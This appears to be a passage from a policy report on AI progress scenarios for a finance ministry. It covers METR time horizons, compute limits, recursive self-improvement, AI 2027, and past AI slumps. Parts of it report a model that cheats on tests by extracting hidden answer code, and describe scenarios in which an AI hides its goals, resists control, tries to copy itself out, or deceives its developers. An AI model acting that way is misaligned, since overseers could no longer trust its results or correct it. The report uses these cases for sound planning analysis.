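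Progress Slows did not last much longer. Starting from GPT-5's newer score, it would reach 12 hours in late 2026 and 16 hours in spring 2027, about a year after Mythos Preview.

But these results do not show that Progress Continues was right. The first doubling takes seven months in all three cases where progress goes on, so they are nearly identical until May 2026. Each puts the horizon at about 6.5 hours in April 2026, or just under 8 hours if the count starts with GPT-5's release in August 2025. The whole interval for Mythos Preview is above both estimates. Even Progress Accelerates was too slow, because it started with a seven-month doubling time and would not reach a four-month one until 2028. The team varied how the rate might change but gave every case the same starting rate, and that assumption was the first to fail.

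The 80% horizon gives a partial check, because METR has more tasks at those lengths. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes on the old task set. Two doublings would make that 104 minutes, but the estimate for Mythos Preview is 3.1 hours. The change of tasks may explain part of the difference, but it would have to explain a large part for the result to fit a seven-month doubling time.

### How far to trust the measurements

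Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR describes the result for Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", and planners should use that figure rather than 17.4. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Human testers had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more under timed conditions, so METR relied on estimates for the rest.

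Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which other companies released around the same time as Opus 4.6, scored about 6 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 is real or a statistical artefact.

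Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system exploited bugs in the tests and in one task extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Starting again from GPT-5's newer score, the OECD's middle case, Progress Continues, reaches 11.3 hours in the autumn of 2026 and 270 hours in 2029. Depending on how METR scores the cheating, the same test result could put AI a few months or three years ahead of that scenario.

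Longer tasks can fix some of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November 2026 as evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Systems did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest systems came closer to the required standard than those from a year earlier.

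A ministry cares more about the useful work AI can do than about its test performance, and the evidence for rapid growth in useful work is weaker. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's research tasks and finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would imply. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is still a good reason to write separate base cases for test performance and useful work, and to avoid assuming that useful work will grow as fast as test performance.

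### Choosing the years to fit

Anyone who extends a trend has to decide which years to measure it over. METR's January table has three answers:

| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 12 hours becomes, after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 1 year of work |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14 years of work |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 550 years of work |

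The last column is calculated at 167 hours to the working month, and only the first row gives a figure that would be very useful to a planner. All three trends fit the past reasonably well. Over one year they differ by a factor of about five, which a plan might be able to allow for, but over four years by a factor of more than 500.

A long window includes more systems and is less sensitive to any one result, but it mixes the chatbots of 2023 with GPT-2, a 2019 system that could do almost nothing on METR's scale. A short window is closer to present conditions but depends on a few noisy points. The trend also depends on the set of tasks. When METR changed the set in January, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the line steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023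 fell from 165 days to 131 with no change in the systems. After the March correction, it was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

The OECD team chose the longest window. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the time horizon, found the seven-month doubling time but added that growth might have sped up since 2024. A later METR study, which the team used for its starting values, put the faster rate at about four months. Seven months was a defensible choice in October 2025 because the evidence for a change was thin. Using the four-month rate in one of the cases as well would have been safer, since the set would then have covered a disagreement already reported in the sources.

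The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. METR fits an exponential because, in the data up to March 2025, it matched much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which shoots up towards infinity at a fixed date. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens. METR doesn't fit one because it has seen no slowing, and without data from the flatter part, small differences in the measurements would produce very different ceilings. The exponential is therefore a fair summary of the record so far, but it doesn't show when growth will stop. A planner has to look at what goes into making the systems to estimate that.

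The rate of improvement may be changing. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated the AI company Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the difference to AI's help with the research. The estimate covers one company and tasks that are easy to measure, so it belongs in a breakthrough case until the public record shows the same speedup.

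### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power and data, and both require money and electricity. The figures here come from Hobbs and colleagues and mostly date from 2024 and 2025.

The computing power used to train the largest models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. If that rate continues, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks such trends, estimated that this was feasible. Electricity is likely to become the first limit, at around that date. Shortages of chips and data could arise at about the same time or slightly later.

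A training run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts. When the researchers made the estimate, all the data centres in the United States used around 20 gigawatts, and the whole country averaged 477. Developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google did for one of its Gemini models, so no single local grid has to supply it all. But the power used for the largest runs has been growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Two more years at that rate would take one run from 6 to about 32 gigawatts, well over what all American data centres used. Anyone writing a base case that runs smoothly from 2026 to 2035 has to explain where this electricity comes from.

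The largest training sets have grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, faster than people are adding text to the web. Video, audio and AI-generated material add to the supply. The generated material works best for tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. If it becomes the main source of new data, progress could continue on METR's tasks but slow in tax administration.

The computing cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, a run that cost $500 million in 2025 would cost about $86 billion in 2030. In 2025, Goldman Sachs expected the five American companies with the highest capital spending to spend $736 billion across 2025 and 2026, but investors will eventually want revenue to match. Money could therefore limit the size of runs before electricity does, perhaps suddenly, because investors can change their minds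 quickly.

One input's rapid growth was already close to its limit. Around 2024, companies began training models to reason through problems step by step, and the computing power used for this training grew about tenfold a year. It could grow faster than the total because it started as a small share of it. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that it would catch up with the total in 2026 and could then grow only about fourfold a year. This is a reason to doubt that the 89-day doubling time, which covers those years, will last until 2030. METR reported exponential growth in November 2026, which suggests that any slowdown from this cause had not yet become obvious.

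Reaching a limit on computing power would probably slow progress rather than stop it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in computing power, the total gain is about 11 times a year. If computing power stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, the gain would fall to 2.8 times a year. Assuming that the time horizon depends on the combined total, its doubling time would become about 2.3 times as long, rising from seven months to sixteen. This rough estimate may be too optimistic, because some analysts think the best new methods only help when developers can test them on ever larger models.

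### The trouble with "business as usual"

Climate researchers have long argued about RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway that was mistaken for a base case. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters explain in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the pathway was meant for exploring an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would take roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Researchers, officials and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", and readers took its results for what would happen if the world carried on as before.

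The label did harm because it hid the assumption about coal use. Someone who knew only the label had no reason to compare that assumption with actual coal use, which would have shown the two diverging. The label also distorted the assessment of policies, since a measure looks more effective when the future without it is unrealistically bad.

A planner could make the same mistake with AI by extending the 89-day doubling time to 2030 and calling the result "current trends", without mentioning that the trend relied on an input growing tenfold a year. The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make. An official who has seen many technologies disappoint may see Progress Stalls as the cautious default, although that scenario required six years of steady growth to end almost at once. Both cases belong in a set of scenarios, with names that make their assumptions clear.

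### Stating and re-dating a base case

A base case should contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce it and to notice when it has failed. For the finance ministry, it might read as follows:

> On METR's software tasks, the best public system had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon continues to double every 129 days, as it has for systems released since 2023. It reaches about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. With a doubling time of 104 to 158 days, it would be between 250 and 1,200 hours. Computing power, electricity, data and funding continue to grow at their recent rates.

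Progress Continues has a horizon of 30 hours at the end of 2027, or 47 hours if it starts from GPT-5's newer score. It reaches 585 hours in June 2030, while the ministry's version reaches that length in early 2028. A ministry that had copied the OECD's base case in February 2026 would have finished its consultation with a plan more than two years behind the trend.

The range in this example covers only the doubling time, but the starting value is uncertain too. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours, every later value arrives 129 days late, whether the target is a week of work or a year. If the true doubling time is 158 days, the delay grows by 29 days with each doubling and exceeds nine months after ten doublings. The starting value is therefore worth some effort for a budget that ends in 2027, but a plan for 2030 depends much more on the doubling time.

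Starting from the current best system also tends to exaggerate the forecast, because a record score probably reflects some luck in testing. The fitted trend line is a better starting point. A forecast that extends two or three years of data much further than that into the future should include a slower version, such as the 196-day rate.

The ministry should revise the base case on a schedule, perhaps every six months, and sooner if two successive leading systems fall outside the range. One surprising result isn't enough, because METR's intervals are wide. If METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, as it did in January and November 2026, the planners need to convert the old figures, using a system METR tested on both sets of tasks, before deciding whether the case has failed.

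When the base case changes, the other cases have to change too. A plateau case that still levels off at a horizon of four or five hours on software tasks describes systems from 2025, and an official who tests a budget against it will find that AI makes little difference. If progress stopped at the level of early 2026, companies would still have systems with a horizon of 12 hours or more, and years to learn how to use them.

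## Breakthrough cases with good and bad outcomes

In the OECD's accelerating case, each doubling speeds up by 10%, a largely arbitrary figure. A breakthrough case is more useful to a planner if it also gives a cause, because the cause affects how long the speed-up could last and what could stop it.

### What could make progress faster

A breakthrough could come from a new method. Step-by-step reasoning is a recent example. Methods like this tend to bring large gains at first and smaller ones later, so they may speed up progress for a few years rather than permanently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests one that could matter more: a way for systems to learn from very few examples and keep learning after release.

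A jump in investment could also speed up AI progress for as long as the money lasted. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one impressive result in 2026 might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer could not repeat. Local opposition can also block investment. It ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

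The third possibility is that AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each improvement then makes the next one easier to find, so progress could keep accelerating. The end point is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable.

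### The feedback model

Economists study this possibility with a formula they first used for innovation in general. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how little computing power it needs for a given result, so that *A* doubles when the same result takes half the computing power. Let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* *R*^λ *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. λ describes how much extra effort helps. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate, partly because they duplicate one another's work. β describes how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises.

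Now suppose that AI systems do the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *kA*, where *k* is another constant, gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* *k*^λ *A*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.45, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's accelerating case. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before, even though AI is doing all the research.

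This is why complete automation would not be enough by itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but he assumed that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. It warns that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1.

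### Bottlenecks

The formula treats research as a single activity, but AI speeds up some parts much more than others. Suppose a project takes 80 days of coding and analysis and 20 days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if the coding and analysis were instant, the project would take 20 days, a fivefold speed-up. It would be shorter still, at 18 days, if the coding and analysis were ten times as fast and the waiting time were halved.

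Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because its Claude models now produce so much code that human review has become the constraint.

Experiments may be harder to speed up than code review. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers would still have to share that computing power. Some components also have little room left to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

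Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving, and progress then slows until the rest catches up. A planner could write a breakthrough case with two very fast years followed by a return to trend. This would test a budget differently from a case in which the acceleration never ends.

### The evidence so far

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set the return to research (λ/β in the formula above) at 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has grown at about the same rate. They then use the relationship between computing power and test scores to calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra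 point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. If AI had given them no help at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

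This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. Using that estimate, with research effort still growing threefold, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the feedback would already exceed. But the fourfold figure is probably much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough best guess of 1.55 times, or about 3% a point, which is below either threshold. The main uncertainty is therefore how much AI raises productivity, which staff surveys measure poorly.

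Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, it at least does large pieces under close direction, but it does not work entirely by itself in any measured area. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If the 26% had become instant and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast, so a steep rise in the index can accompany a modest rise in speed.

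Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at the company, which nearly contradicts this finding, but the low end of METR's range is 1.3 times. Even a real doubling need not be self-sustaining, since AI could make research twice as fast and then speed it up little further.

Companies are behaving as if AI's help is valuable. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power that goes to AI coding rose a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows daily AI spending for the median OpenAI researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But these figures measure computing use and spending, so they don't show how many useful ideas resulted.

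METR tried to measure that with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% had cost about $2,500 of human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for about four percentage points at the human rate. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to a robot that picks the low apples, or easy improvements, and leaves the high ones for people. The contest's code was already highly optimised, so few easy improvements were left.

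Outsiders depend on the information companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more informative measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. For now the evidence supports including a self-sustaining acceleration in a set of scenarios, but not using it as the base case.

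### AI 2027

The best-known breakthrough scenario is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as it uses each AI system to build the next. It begins with unreliable assistants in mid-2025. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than its staff could manage alone. In 2027 the company passes four milestones:

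| Milestone | Date in the story | Assumed speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in an interview with Lawfare that a superhuman coder is as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. A superhuman researcher can also choose and interpret experiments. At 25 times normal speed, a year's progress takes about two weeks, and at 2,000 times it takes less than five hours.

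The team dated the later milestones by estimating how long people would need to get from each one to the next, then dividing by the assumed speedup. It estimated that the first gap would take about four years of human research, or about five months if progress is 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. It estimated the last gap at roughly 95 years, and in the story AI closes it in a few weeks.

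Amdahl's law shows how demanding these assumptions are. For research to go 25 times as fast, no more than 4% of the original work can remain at the old speed. For it to go 2,000 times as fast, the limit is 0.05%. The team argues that better researchers need fewer experiments, so the slow part shrinks too. That is plausible for a while, but nobody has tested it at close to these speeds.

The story has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain keeps using a system that its staff suspect of deceiving them. If it does, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it doesn't, people regain control of the systems, but only a few of them hold it.

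### Where the dates came from

The date of the first milestone came from a separate timelines model with two versions. One extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other started from tests of research engineering and estimated how long it would take to close each remaining gap between the tests and real work.

A physicist who writes as titotal criticized both versions in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In many runs of the first version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, an assumption the OECD later made too. If the first doubling takes four months, a superhuman coder ten doublings away would arrive in 26 months. If today's systems had a horizon a thousand times shorter, the coder would be twenty doublings away but would arrive only nine months later. Titotal objected that a forecast based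 on the time horizon should depend much more on the horizon's current length. He also found that a graph the team had circulated did not match the curve in its model.

Lifland accepted several of the corrections and changed the model. He still defended some form of accelerating curve, because a system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't justify a bend in 2025 or the figure of 10%. The team replaced the model in December 2025, and the new one predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had.

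The scenario did not depend entirely on the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that more detail makes a story easier to examine but less likely to come true as written. A ministry should therefore use *AI 2027* to study how one event might lead to another, and take dates from other sources.

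### How the story has done so far

In early 2026 the team graded its own forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. It later revised that figure upwards. At a constant 65%, the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028 and superintelligence in May 2029. The delay could easily grow or shrink, because most of the story's acceleration comes after 2025.

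The comparison is closer for research speed. In the story, AI made algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and Redwood guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast that spring. These figures measure different things, since faster staff may still have to wait for experiments. The story's multiplier rises to 3 by January 2027, which is the top of METR's range for Anthropic in October.

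Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already written a scenario in this form, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the following five years one at a time. It was published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to the *AI 2027* website, it foresaw models that reason in written steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million, but it also contained many errors. For example, it predicted that AI would not play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level until 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. One good record from one forecaster is weak evidence that his next scenario will be accurate, but it shows that a year-by-year scenario can be specific enough for readers to check.

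### The British "Take-Off" case

In the UK Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, automated research produces rapid improvements, as in *AI 2027*, but they start later, in 2029. The leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI also does much of the research in the office's Transformation Economy scenario, but with diminishing returns because computing power and good data are scarce. In the feedback model, λ/β is above 1 in Take-Off and below 1 in Transformation Economy.

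In Take-Off, scientists make decades of discoveries in a few years, clinical trials go faster, and economic growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom. But unemployment rises above recession levels, and only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs. Asset owners receive most of the gains, and their spending keeps the economy growing while millions of others have less to spend.

The leading American companies form a partnership with their government, which controls access to new systems. Its Five Eyes allies get limited use several months later, and the public waits several months more. China is close behind, so both sides hurry. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training and resists control while appearing to cooperate. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials explain such incidents away because they fear losing the race.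 By 2030 the system has significant control over critical systems.

The British set has no breakthrough scenario with a good outcome, so a ministry that used only Take-Off could not tell which of the scenario's problems came from the speed of AI progress and which from bad decisions.

### Korinek's economic scenarios

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek worked out how the speed of AI progress would affect wages in three cases. In the first, AI automates some tasks and creates others, much as earlier technologies did. The other two involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do everything human workers can do. AGI arrives after 20 years in one case and after 5 in the other.

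The model behind them comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a paper with Donghyun Suh. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines gradually learn harder ones. Investment in machines raises wages by making people more productive at the tasks they still do, while automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks that machines cannot yet do, wages can rise indefinitely. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. Wages can fall even before then if automation moves faster than investment.

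Output grows faster in both AGI cases than in the first, so wages fall while the country as a whole gets richer. This is the most useful part of the model for a finance ministry, because a tax system that relies on wages would lose revenue during a boom. The money to replace that revenue would exist as profits and returns on capital. The 5-year case leaves much less time to change the tax law. The model does not cover AI systems that disobey their owners or conflict between countries over those systems, so its AGI cases are about as orderly as such a transition could be.

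### What separates a good outcome from a bad one

Taken together, these scenarios point to four conditions that can vary while the speed stays the same. The last column describes a counterpart to Take-Off that a planner could add to the British set:

| Condition | In Take-Off | In a good case at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems act as intended | The leading system hides its goals, and nobody can verify its reasoning | Developers can check what a system is aiming at, and withdraw it if they cannot |
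| Control | One partnership directs the most capable systems | Courts, legislatures and competitors can limit whoever runs them |
| Sharing of gains | Asset owners receive most of the income | Taxes or wider ownership bring the gains to people who lose their wages |
| Cooperation between states | An arms race, with blocs of allies | Rivals agree on safety standards and can check compliance |

A country can meet the first condition but not the others. In Transformation Economy, systems mostly do what their operators want, but control and profits are concentrated abroad. The better ending of *AI 2027* has the same weakness in a more extreme form, since obedient systems give great power to the few people who control them.

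The conditions also affect one another. In Take-Off, officials dismiss warnings about the leading system because they fear China, so an agreement that slowed both sides would also make the systems safer. Giving more companies access to the best systems would limit the power of any one company but also give criminals more opportunities.

Faster progress makes all four conditions harder to meet. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a rapid acceleration could turn a small technical lead into a large gap in power, and that institutions and safeguards would have less time to adapt. A planner can hold speed constant to see the effect of each condition, but shouldn't assume that a good outcome is equally likely at every speed.

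### The case that adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind most of these stories, that a leap in capability would quickly transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that this last process sets the pace of economic and social change. Factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines and retrain their staff.

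They expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think test scores are misleading because a law exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's job. Many kinds of knowledge also come only from practice in the real world, where experiments are slow and failures can be expensive or deadly. A computer can play millions of games of chess against itself overnight, but a driverless car has to learn on actual roads. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, because organisations decide what it may do. As machines take over more tasks, more human work will consist of directing and checking them. They therefore want governments to focus on building resilience, for example through stronger cyber defences, rather than on preventing one hypothetical superintelligence.

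Surveys of firms have so far found little effect from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

AI companies are the main exception to slow adoption. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, and in August about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any given time. A company that builds AI can adopt it without waiting for a regulator or another firm's purchasing department, so the feedback loop could run while most offices changed slowly. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this with a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving software and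 solving other easily checked problems, but not at most work in the economy. Attackers can also use AI against organisations that have not adopted it, such as a tax office. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, but this only helps organisations that install the fixes promptly.

Later in 2025, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree about whether it will arrive soon, and about whether people would first have to reorganise their work around a sufficiently capable system, as they did for the electric motor, or the system could do most of the reorganising itself.

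## Plateau and disillusionment in AI's past and in scenarios

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow even if AI keeps improving. Others expect AI systems to stop improving, or funding to run out. People often call any of these an "AI winter", but the phrase is too vague for a finance ministry, because each would affect tax revenue differently.

### Four ways for AI to disappoint

The capabilities of the best systems can stop improving. People can use the systems less than expected, or gain less from them. Investors and governments can stop paying for new ones. Public opinion can turn against AI. Any of these can happen without the others.

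The speed of passenger aircraft is a clear example from outside AI of a capability that stopped improving. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Airlines kept buying aircraft that were no faster, and passenger numbers rose from about 100 million in 1960 to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to recommend treatments for bacterial infections, failed only in adoption. In a blind test published in 1979, outside experts judged its advice acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best of the Stanford specialists in the same test. Doctors never used it in practice, partly because nobody had settled who would be liable for its mistakes. Programs of this type nevertheless attracted large sums of money over the next few years.

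Funders have also withdrawn from work that succeeded. In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began paying for systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met the target in 1976, and DARPA declined to pay for a follow-up.

People can come to distrust a technology and still use it more. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 50% were in 2025. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

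One kind of disappointment can cause another. If companies gain little from AI, investors may stop paying for larger training runs, and capabilities may then level off. But a planner who treats all four kinds as a single event can't tell which one affects the budget or notice when only one has begun.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

AI's first slump began with translation. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might translate usefully in important fields within three to five years. The US government, which wanted to read Soviet science, spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade.

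In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no prospect of it soon. People had to correct the output so heavily that it saved little or nothing. The committee also found that the government had no shortage of human translators, so even a somewhat better machine would have competed with people who already did the work well and cheaply.

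The committee recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science and for tools to help human translators. Funders acted mainly on the negative findings, and most American work on machine translation ended within a few years. John Hutchins, a historian of the field, criticised the committee for considering only the needs of American agencies that read Russian. Canada had to publish in two languages and the European Community in several, so both had far more to translate. In 1976 the European Commission acquired Systran, which grew out of the Georgetown work. A year later, a system from Montreal began translating Canadian weather forecasts.

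Research in the United States took longer to recover. It was thin for about twenty years and revived properly only in the late 1980s, when a group at IBM began translating with statistics from large collections of existing translations instead of handwritten rules. A buyer with a narrow enough task, though, could get a useful system ten years into that period.

### The Lighthill report and the replies

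Britain's AI slump started with a review by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, commissioned the review and published it in 1973. Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, was useful engineering. Computer models of the brain were useful to biologists and psychologists. The third category, the "bridge", consisted mostly of robots and general problem-solving programs and was supposed to connect the other two, but Lighthill thought it had failed.

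His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans. A method that works on a table with a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in a factory, and a faster computer helps very little.

The Council printed replies in the same volume. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the middle category was basic research with aims of its own. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought AI's main value was to the study of the mind, which he proposed to call cognitive science. His colleague Donald Michie defended the robots, but the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham was more sympathetic to Lighthill. John McCarthy of Stanford objected that Lighthill had left out the actual subject, how problem-solving works whether a brain or a machine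 does it. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

Lighthill was right that the methods of 1973 would not scale up, but the basic research was worth doing, as Sutherland and McCarthy argued, though neither could say when it would produce useful results. The Council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Robotics at Edinburgh lost its funding, but researchers there kept working on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions.

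Japan later based a national computing project on logic programming. The project alarmed the British government, which launched the Alvey Programme in 1983. The programme had £350 million of public and private money over five years, and AI was one of its main subjects. British AI funding had taken about ten years to recover, and it recovered because of a foreign rival rather than a reassessment of Lighthill's arguments.

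### Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

During the AI boom of the 1980s, companies paid for expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for each computer it sold, and by its own estimate saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies set up AI departments, and many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began its ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, translate and converse. In response, DARPA started a programme a year later that would spend about $1 billion over a decade.

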